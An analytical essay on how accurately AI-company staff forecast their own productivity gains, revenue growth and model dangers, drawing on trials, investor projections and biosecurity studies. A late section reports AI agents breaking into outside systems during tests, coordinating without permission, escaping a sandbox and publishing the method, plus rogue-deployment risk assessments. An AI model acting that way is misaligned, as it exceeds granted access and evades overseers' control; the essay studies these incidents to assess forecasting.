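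overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.67x. If the engineer has to spend ten extra hours checking the AI's code, the speed-up falls to 1.25x.

The engineer on this project could honestly report a 4x speed-up when thinking about coding, while a manager who counts finished projects sees 1.43x. Someone who counts lines of code could get a third answer. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote 47% more code with AI for each hour they had expected a task to take. A company that measured productivity in lines of code would have recorded a gain, even though AI slowed the programmers down. If AI has the same effect on code volume in this project, the number of lines written per week will roughly double (1.43 × 1.47 = 2.1).

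Anthropic's staff face bottlenecks like these. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that agents in employees' sessions spent 80% of the time waiting for a person. If the agents worked twice as fast, a session would be only 10% shorter. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown. The share of sessions spent managing agents, for example writing instructions for them or building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%.

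The example is too pessimistic because it assumes that people keep working in the same way. An engineer can start a second agent while the first is busy. A researcher who can test an idea in an hour may spend less time deciding whether it is worth testing. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that faster coding could ease the other bottlenecks in this way. People who reorganize their work around AI should therefore gain more than the formula implies, although nobody has measured how much more.

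### From faster staff to faster progress

For forecasts of AGI, the number that matters most is how much faster AI itself improves. This depends on computing power as well as labor, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments. Greenblatt's rough formula for the pace of AI research is:

research pace = (speed-up of staff)^0.55 × (growth in computing for experiments)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast with the same computing, research goes about 2.15 times as fast, because Greenblatt's calculation raises staff speed to the power of 0.55. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓). He estimates that staff work 1.55 times as fast, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He was unsure of the exponents.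 If staff worked four times as fast, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast with a staff exponent of 0.3 and 2.1 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7.

Anthropic also concluded that its staff's 4x meant less than a doubling of progress. But it estimated that a doubling would require a speed-up roughly ten times larger, or about 40x. By Greenblatt's formula, 5.3x is enough, and 40x would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic may think computing power limits research much more than Greenblatt thinks it does, or its staff's "4x" may be a loose impression that doesn't match his measure. Anthropic's conclusion is reassuring only if its formula is right, and it did not publish the formula.

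Later evidence made the staff's estimate look less inflated. At the low end, METR estimated in October that Anthropic's progress was 1.3 times as fast, mostly because of AI. By Greenblatt's formula, even that requires staff to work about twice as fast. His estimate of 1.55x may therefore have been too low by the autumn, though Anthropic had better models by then than in April.

### Output records as a check

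Anthropic's October 2026 report by Wilmers and colleagues used the company's own records, which don't depend on how productive people feel. Commits (saved batches of code changes) per engineer had reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary. Engineers were already using AI in December, so this increase came on top of any earlier gains.

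To separate the effect of AI from other changes, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had started using coding agents with 74 who had not yet started. They counted an engineer as a user from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between engineers and for anything that affected everyone in the same month. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reported that engineers added much more code once they adopted agents. Colleagues were no more likely to delete or undo the agents' code within 90 days than code the same engineer had written by hand in the same month and part of the codebase.

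These results are strong evidence that Anthropic's gains are real, but they don't show whether the speed-up is 1.5x or 4x. The report warned that more code does not necessarily mean better code or more business, and that engineers had not adopted the tools at random, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) noted. An engineer might start using agents just as a large coding project begins, and would have written more code anyway. If engineers write five times as much code with the same share of mistakes, there are also five times as many mistakes to find.

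Records from other departments measure results closer to what a business wants, such as signed contracts rather than commits. Sales staff who adopted agents closed more deals, but the individual gains that 华尔街见闻 described were modest. One account manager estimated that AI had automated about 20% of routine work, which would make that work 1.25 times as fast. Another could hold 30% more client meetings. Neither is an engineer, so their gains are weak evidence about the 4x figure.

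Both times Anthropic published staff estimates of their own speed-up alongside code output, the estimates were lower than the increase in code. In 2025, employees reported a 50% gain, while each engineer was merging 67% more code changes per day. In 2026, the median researcher reported a 4x speed-up, while engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024. Anthropic called the 8x "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The State of AI. Employees seem to understand that some of the extra code is worth little.

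AI staff may be judging their speed by how much code gets written. With AI, the programmers in METR's first trial wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected to work, but their tasks took about 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more per hour actually worked. That is close to the 25% speed-up they believed AI had given them. METR did not test this explanation, and the match may be a coincidence, but it would explain why people felt faster while their tasks took longer.

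### Believers and other users

People can overestimate their speed-up without believing in AGI. METR recruited the programmers in its trial for their experience with open-source projects, not for their views on AI's future. Economists and machine-learning experts made almost the same error when they predicted the trial's result. The machine-learning group included people from leading AI companies, who are more likely than economists to expect AGI soon. If that belief were the main cause of the error, the machine-learning group should have predicted a noticeably larger speed-up than the economists did.

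Staff at ordinary companies also feel faster while problems build up elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. Developers notice their extra output at once, but someone else may deal with the bugs weeks later.

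In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, Anthropic's staff were more than twice as likely as Americans who use AI at work to report a speed-up of at least 4x on a task. Belief in AI could explain part of the difference, but so could better tools and the large amount of programming at Anthropic.

Believers in near-term AGI also disagree about the size of the speed-up. Greenblatt is one, but his estimate was less than half the staff's. Anthropic's safety assessors, who work for a company that expects powerful AI very soon, also discounted their colleagues' claims. A fair test would ask the participants in a randomized trial when they expect AGI and compare how far believers and doubters misjudge their own speed, but nobody has published one.

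As models improved, the gap between belief and measurement probably narrowed, at least on whether AI helped at all. In early 2025 programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. By 2026 it was almost certainly speeding them up, and the dispute was about how much. The upward trend in staff estimates may also be more reliable than the estimates themselves. The programmers in METR's first trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25/0.84). If Anthropic's staff did the same in both surveys, their true speed-up was about 1.0x in August 2025 and 2.7x the following April. The first figure is close to what METR found in the experiment that began that August. But Anthropic changed its questions and methods between surveys, and the size of the error may have changed too.

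To estimate a speed-up, employees have to imagine doing their job without AI, which is becoming harder. One Anthropic engineer had not written a line of code in five months, according to The Next Web. The company also tripled in size in a year, so most of its staff have never worked there without strong AI tools.

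## Forecasts of demand and revenue

Users and revenue are much easier to count than productivity, so they give a better test of how well AI company staff predict the effects of their work. OpenAI's employees made early predictions of this kind in November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and guessed far too low.

### The bets on ChatGPT

Some employees who knew about ChatGPT's launch started a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). Brockman announced that ChatGPT had reached 1 million users within five days, ten times the highest guess.

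According to techyes (2024), most people in an internal Slack poll guessed between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When one person suggested a million, which turned out to be close, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. The two accounts conflict if they describe the same event, but there may have been two polls, or the person who said a million may never have placed a bet. By either account, most of these believers in AI greatly underestimated demand for their own product.

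The low guesses were probably sincere. Nick Turley, who worked on the release, later said he would not have shipped right before a holiday week if he had known it would be a big deal. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that fall to work on more specialized products.

One possible reason is that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August. A chatbot built on an older model may have seemed ordinary to staff who had used GPT-4, while most of the public had never used anything as good. If so, early access to better models made staff worse at predicting demand, though it should have helped them predict what AI would be able to do.

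The bets are only one piece of evidence, since everyone was guessing about the same launch. But demand still strained OpenAI's systems more than two years later. In March 2025, a new image generator brought ChatGPT a million new users in an hour, and Altman described the demand as "biblical" (Fortune, 2025).

### What the companies told investors

Journalists have obtained several of the revenue projections that OpenAI and Anthropic gave investors. Reuters, The New York Times and Bloomberg reported OpenAI's, and The Information and Reuters reported most of Anthropic's. Some projections are for a full year's revenue, and others are for annualized revenue, usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

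| Company and date of projection | What it projected | Low or only case | High case | Actual | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, December 2022 | 2024 revenue | $1 billion | None reported | $3.7 billion | 3.7 times the projection |
| OpenAI, September 2024 | 2025 revenue | $11.6 billion | None reported | $13.07 billion | 13% above |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | 2025 revenue | $12.7 billion | None reported | $13.07 billion | 3% above |
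| OpenAI, March 2025 | 2026 revenue | $29.4 billion | None reported | About $35 billion (estimate) | About 19% above |
| Anthropic, December 2023 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2024 | $0.85 billion | None reported | About $1 billion | About 18% above |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | 2025 revenue | $2.2 billion | Not compared here | Nearly $4.6 billion | 2.1 times the low case |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | 2027 revenue | $12 billion | $34.5 billion | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | High case almost reached before 2027 began |
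| Anthropic, October 2025 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | $20 billion | $26 billion | $47 billion by May 2026 | 81% above the high case, seven months early |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Revenue that quarter | $10.9 billion | None reported | $11.6 billion | 6% above |

The figure for OpenAI's 2025 revenue comes from an audited statement described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figure for Anthropic's 2025 revenue comes from a draft securities filing that Dina (2026) covered in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's annualized revenue for May. The newsletter Augment Pulse reported Anthropic's projection for the second quarter, which the company apparently made when much of the quarter was already over.

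The 2026 figure for OpenAI is an estimate because the year isn't over. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50% from the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, according to 杨's *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (2026). These growth rates imply that OpenAI took in about $22 billion in the first nine months. It would add about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter if revenue stays at its November level.

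Every projection in the table was too low. Anthropic's errors were mostly larger than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic was smaller and growing faster. Anthropic's revenue passed the top of one of its two ranges in the table seven months early, and will pass the top of the other a year early unless sales collapse in December. Like the financial executives that Ben-David and colleagues studied, Anthropic seems to have set its ranges too narrow, although it did not say how confident it was in them.

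These errors are not independent, because one boom in demand for AI affected several rows. Anthropic also gained some revenue that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. In early 2025 the two companies projected a combined $14.9 billion in revenue for that year, using Anthropic's low case. Their actual revenue was about $17.7 billion, or 19% more, which is a much smaller error than Anthropic's alone. These totals are rough because the companies have calculated revenue differently.

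### The targets OpenAI missed

OpenAI's internal targets, by contrast, were too high. It missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It also missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait" and said it was "firing on all cylinders", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. By November 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, so it reached the user goal less than a year late.

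City AM's *OpenAI-linked shares plummet after it fails to hit growth targets* reported that OpenAI had missed its annual revenue target. Yet its 2025 revenue was slightly higher than the $12.7 billion it had projected that March. Presumably the internal target was higher than the projection, or OpenAI raised it later in the year. Whether OpenAI seems too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore depends on whether one compares its revenue with the target or the projection.

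The latest shortfall is larger. OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and 20% below what it had expected internally, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That implies it had expected about $62 billion. The $50 billion figure is itself partly a forecast, because OpenAI combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, as Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

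### Anthropic's filing and the cost of computing

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2 before the company went public, added its third-quarter results. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million loss.

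Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing it had bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss overstates the setback.

Amodei had chosen not to buy enough computing for tenfold annual growth, in case growth was only fivefold. Revenue then grew 144% in the second quarter, a rate that would multiply it about 35 times in a year, and Anthropic had to pay high prices for extra short-term computing. In the third quarter, growth slowed to 47%, which would multiply revenue 4.7 times in a year, just under the fivefold rate he had feared.

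This is also good evidence that Anthropic really underestimated demand. A company might show investors a low forecast because it's easy to beat, but it would have no reason to pay extra for computing it knew it would need.

Anthropic has since committed to much more spending. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) put its commitments at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months. But many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

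Even so, these commitments don't depend on AGI. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was already running at $68 billion a year. The company also has other costs to cover, so it needs its sales to keep growing and then stay high. But counting on that is a far smaller bet than buying enough computing power for a company earning $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

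OpenAI's forecasts of its spending were much less accurate than its forecasts of sales. In September 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn more than $17 billion in cash in 2026, up from about $7 billion in an earlier projection. By December 2026 the figure was $45 billion, according to Forlini. That was more than six times the earlier projection, even though revenue was likely to beat the March 2025 projection.

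OpenAI chooses how much computing to buy, so part of that increase reflects a change of plan. In the spring of 2026, data center commitments of around $600 billion were causing tension between Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. A cost projection can fail because the company becomes more ambitious, and a strong belief in near-term AGI might be one reason it does.

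Anthropic's record of forecasting its finances is mixed. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company did not expect to break even until 2028. In January 2026, The Information reported that running its models for customers had cost 23% more than Anthropic expected. But *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. Sales grew fast enough to more than offset the higher costs, at least for a while.

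### Why a projection may differ from what a company believes

Companies that expect to raise money again have a reason to give investors cautious forecasts. They can ask for a higher price in the next round if they beat a forecast, and may have to explain themselves if they miss it. A miss can also hurt other firms. When news of OpenAI's missed targets broke in April, shares in SoftBank, CoreWeave and Oracle, which all have financial ties to OpenAI, fell sharply.

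US law protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but not in initial public offerings, so their prospectuses rarely contain a revenue forecast. In its filing, Anthropic said only, "we expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time".

A company that needs money immediately has an incentive to project higher revenue, because a higher projection helps to justify a higher valuation. *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a target for annualized revenue in October 2026 to try to reassure investors. Sales managers also set targets above what they expect, to make staff work harder. Leaked projections tend to be skewed upward too, because a company's most optimistic case makes the best headline.

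Most of these problems don't apply to the bets on ChatGPT. The employees who made them had no investors to impress or sales quota to meet, and they still guessed too low.

### Believers who guessed too low

OpenAI's staff bet on too few users, and Anthropic's revenue forecasts to investors were too low. These errors show that believing in AGI doesn't always make people overpredict. They don't show that insiders were unusually modest, because outside forecasters also underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue.

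The pattern resembles the one in Google's prediction markets, where employees were too optimistic about finishing projects on time but showed no clear bias about the number of users. Belief in the technology may affect building a product and estimating demand for it differently. It probably helps someone imagine what a model will do in two years more than it helps them guess whether an office manager will pay for it.

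Anthropic's revenue projections are also hard to reconcile with its forecast of powerful AI. In early 2025 it gave investors a low-case projection of $12 billion in revenue for 2027. At about the same time, it told the White House that powerful AI could emerge by late 2026 or 2027. Millions of AI workers more capable than Nobel winners should be worth far more than $12 billion a year, even if customers were slow to adopt them. Either the low case assumed that powerful AI would not arrive on that schedule, or the people who wrote the financial plan didn't share Amodei's expectations. Either way, Anthropic was not forecasting like Tetlock's hedgehogs, who base all their forecasts on one big idea.

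But underestimating revenue doesn't make a company well calibrated. A forecast that is off by a factor of two is poor whether it is too high or too low, and a company that underestimates its sales can still be too bold about AGI.

### Why revenue says little about AGI dates

Fast revenue growth is likely if AGI is near, but also if AI is merely a very useful tool for programmers. Suppose someone thinks growth like Anthropic's had a 90% chance of happening if AGI will arrive within five years, and a 60% chance if it won't. Seeing that growth should multiply their odds of AGI by 1.5, so if they started at 50%, they should move only to 60%.

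Revenue also depends on prices and competition. Cheaper AI is a sign of progress, but price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's slower growth to disappointing models, customers' concerns about data retention, stronger competition from OpenAI and possibly a summer lull, none of which has much to do with how close AGI is.

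AI capabilities can advance without revenue rising. OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat in October and November 2026, while its models were proving the local smoothing conjecture, a breakthrough in mathematics. Customers had reportedly not increased their spending, and some early testers disliked the new model for coding.

Revenue could even fall as AGI gets closer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to Kahn. A company that thought it was about to build AI that could improve itself might move chips from customers to its own researchers and accept lower sales.

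## Forecasts of danger

Belief in near-term AGI could lead people at AI companies to forecast too much or too little harm from their models. Someone who expects very powerful AI soon may see danger in models that are too weak to cause it. But someone who thinks AGI is coming anyway, and that their own company will build it most safely, has a motive to believe that the company's models are under control.

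### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version. OpenAI feared people would use larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released bigger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

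By then, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code, instructions or actual cases. Terrorism researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, so it could do at least some of what OpenAI feared. OpenAI also used the staged release to measure how much each larger model added. Readers rated the credibility of the medium model's text 6.07 out of 10, the large model's 6.72 and the full model's 6.91. The small last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

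Nine months without misuse are weak evidence of how dangerous a model was when OpenAI was still withholding it. But other developers had released larger language models since August, and several outside researchers had reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. If text generators of that size had been very dangerous, someone would probably have reported harm by then.

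OpenAI gave no probability of misuse, and its caution doesn't imply that it thought misuse was likely. If a delay loses 1 unit of value and serious misuse would destroy 50, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of serious misuse by more than 2 percentage points. OpenAI had written that August that the problems of large models would grow, and it defended the staged release as a test case for the developers of more powerful models.

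OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse that would grow, but it was too worried about GPT-2. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company stopped state propagandists, a network of fake dating apps and a Russian espionage group that had automated its phishing emails. The models in these cases were far more capable than GPT-2 and came years later.

### A warning with a date

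In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee on July 25 that some steps in causing biological harm require expertise people can't get from Google or textbooks. He said AI could already supply some of this knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" without appropriate guardrails.

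The forecast's deadline therefore fell between July 2025 and July 2026. The forecast concerned what AI would be able to do without safeguards, not whether anyone would carry out an attack. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* left out the condition and reported that Amodei had predicted malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years. Checking the forecast in the testimony would have meant testing models with their safeguards off, but a reader of the article might have waited for an attack instead.

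AI companies began saying that their models might have reached this level almost exactly two years later. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it had reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies called this a precaution, because they could not rule out that their models had this capability. Being unable to rule it out is an easier standard to meet than showing that a model can supply every missing piece, and Amodei's own company, Anthropic, made one of the two assessments.

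Anthropic did have some evidence. In its trial, people who used Opus 4 for a planning exercise scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). A year earlier, Anthropic had found no significant benefit in a trial with 30 experts and an older model. But producing a virus in a laboratory takes much more than a written plan.

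### What novices did in the laboratory

The best test of that difference began just before Amodei's two years were up. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

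Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded at all three. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial.

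| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the groups were small. The virologists' main mistake was greatly overestimating how many beginners could do the work at all, perhaps because it had become routine for them. They expected AI to help proportionally less than the other groups did.

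The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from AI. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably didn't produce the large jump that many people had feared.

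Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Why test scores and harm can diverge

Experts made the opposite mistake about written tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months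 of the survey.

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory trial. Whether the forecasters, including the experts, seem too relaxed or too alarmed therefore depends on which result one looks at.

The two results are compatible. Experts wrote the test's questions in technical language, and an expert who gets a bad answer can often recognize it. Beginners may not know what to ask or when the model is wrong. In the trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and participants with AI requested the right materials no more often than the others, though they made their first requests sooner. Laboratory work also takes physical skill, which may be easier to learn from a video than from text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a separate study in which AI made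 novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer.

Harm requires even more than laboratory success. Suppose a plot has five necessary steps, each with a 30% chance of success. Two depend on knowledge, and the other three depend on materials, manual skill and secrecy. The plot succeeds 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If AI raises the chance of success for each knowledge step to 90%, the plot succeeds 0.9² × 0.3³ = 2.2% of the time. That is nine times as often, but about 98% of such plots still fail.

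The experts' own forecasts show how loosely people connect tests with harm. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. A consistent person with those estimates would give AI at most a 20% chance of doing so in time (0.3/1.5). AI did match them, so that person's risk estimate should have risen to 1.5%. Yet the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed later still gave a median of 0.3% for a slightly broader event. Those who answered again after learning the trial's result lowered their median to 0.2%. These were different groups, but it seems that few forecasters treated AI's test result as the sign of danger that the first group had said it would be.

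Amodei's forecast was probably right about what information AI could provide. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that by September 2026, researchers had shown that frontier models could accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus. Amodei also thought such information could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large attack, but the trial gives little support for that. The trial tested only beginners, so its result doesn't apply to trained biologists. It also used models from the start of his two-to-three-year period, and models have improved a great deal since, so the result could be out of date.

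### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

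These events test the reassuring statements companies had made about their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the preview of Claude Mythos, rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

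Anthropic had foreseen this type of behavior. It wrote in April that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. If the model tried to copy itself to an outside computer, Anthropic thought the most likely reason would be an extreme workaround for a difficult task, not a hidden goal. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, a version of this model escaped a restricted environment as instructed and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. The break-ins also fit Anthropic's description, because the models kept working on their assigned exercises and did not try to hide what they had done.

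But Anthropic had not foreseen how far its models would go or in what situation, and in September it admitted that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real and could not be completed legitimately. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

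That 80% helps explain why a company can honestly consider a danger remote. In July, Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The behavior was rare because the situation was rare, not because the model usually behaved well in it. An average over ordinary tests poorly predicts what will happen when someone makes an unusual mistake.

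In its April assessment, Anthropic also relied partly on having seen no warning signs in earlier models. But an early version of one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had broken into an outside system in January, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The April argument concerned consistent, hidden bad goals, and Anthropic has found none in these incidents. Still, because it overlooked a break-in for seven months, Anthropic should put less weight on an absence of known problems.

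In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the break-ins, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). If it had fully expected events like these, they would have given it no reason to change the rating. But they didn't prove the old rating wrong, because that rating concerned actions that would contribute to catastrophic harm, and it is unclear what probability Anthropic means by "very low".

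OpenAI's earlier position is harder to compare, because its main risk categories rate what a model could do, not how likely it is to act without permission. The closest assessment before the summer was an outside one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially in the coming months.

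METR's forecast was the best of these. Two months after METR published the report, a large group of OpenAI's agents was coordinating without permission. METR had not predicted an attack on another company, and its definition of a rogue deployment doesn't match the incident exactly. It had access to the same kind of private information as the companies' staff, so its greater concern didn't come from knowing less. It had also reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low, and did not think the evidence adequately supported that conclusion (METR, 2026).

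### Why warnings are hard to score

A warning can prevent the harm it describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and screening of DNA orders was mandatory. Suppose people respond to the warning by adopting these measures, and no epidemic occurs that year. That outcome had a 99.6% chance if the experts were right and a 99.7% chance if AI added nothing to the 0.3% baseline, so a year without an epidemic can't show whether the warning was needed.

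One way around this problem is to look at cases where safeguards were missing. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' filters. One of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. People can also download some capable models and remove their safeguards. The lack of any publicly known biological attack using AI is therefore slight evidence that safeguards are not the only thing preventing one.

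Blocked attempts are also hard to count. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Claude refused to help write a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application might have been an early step toward a weapon or an ordinary, if risky, research proposal. Anthropic acknowledged in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that it could not tell whether the work it had stopped was legitimate. Nobody can say how many disasters, if any, such refusals prevented.

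Telling a good forecast of a rare event from a bad one takes a very long time. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of a major epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of seeing none in ten years is 97% according to the first and 86% according to the second, so ten years without one favors the first by only 1.13 to 1. Even a century without one would favor the first by 3.4 to 1.

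Companies can also gain from sounding either alarmed or calm. The National (2026) reported accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are. Frightening claims can attract investors, and strict rules may be easier for a large company to meet than for its smaller rivals. But Amodei told the Senate that the testing he wanted might substantially slow AI development, including his own company's. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him listing Anthropic's strict biological filters among measures that were "very costly to us commercially". Accepting such losses because of a belief is good evidence that the belief is sincere, but not that it is accurate.

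AI developers have just as strong an incentive to reassure. Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that explanation. Reflection, another AI developer, ran a small trial of its model Beam without any laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that neither Beam nor a rival model offered beginners "material bio uplift". But a study that small could easily miss a real effect, and it compared the two models with each other. A developer preparing to release a model has an interest in treating an inconclusive result as good news.

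### Too alarmed or too calm?

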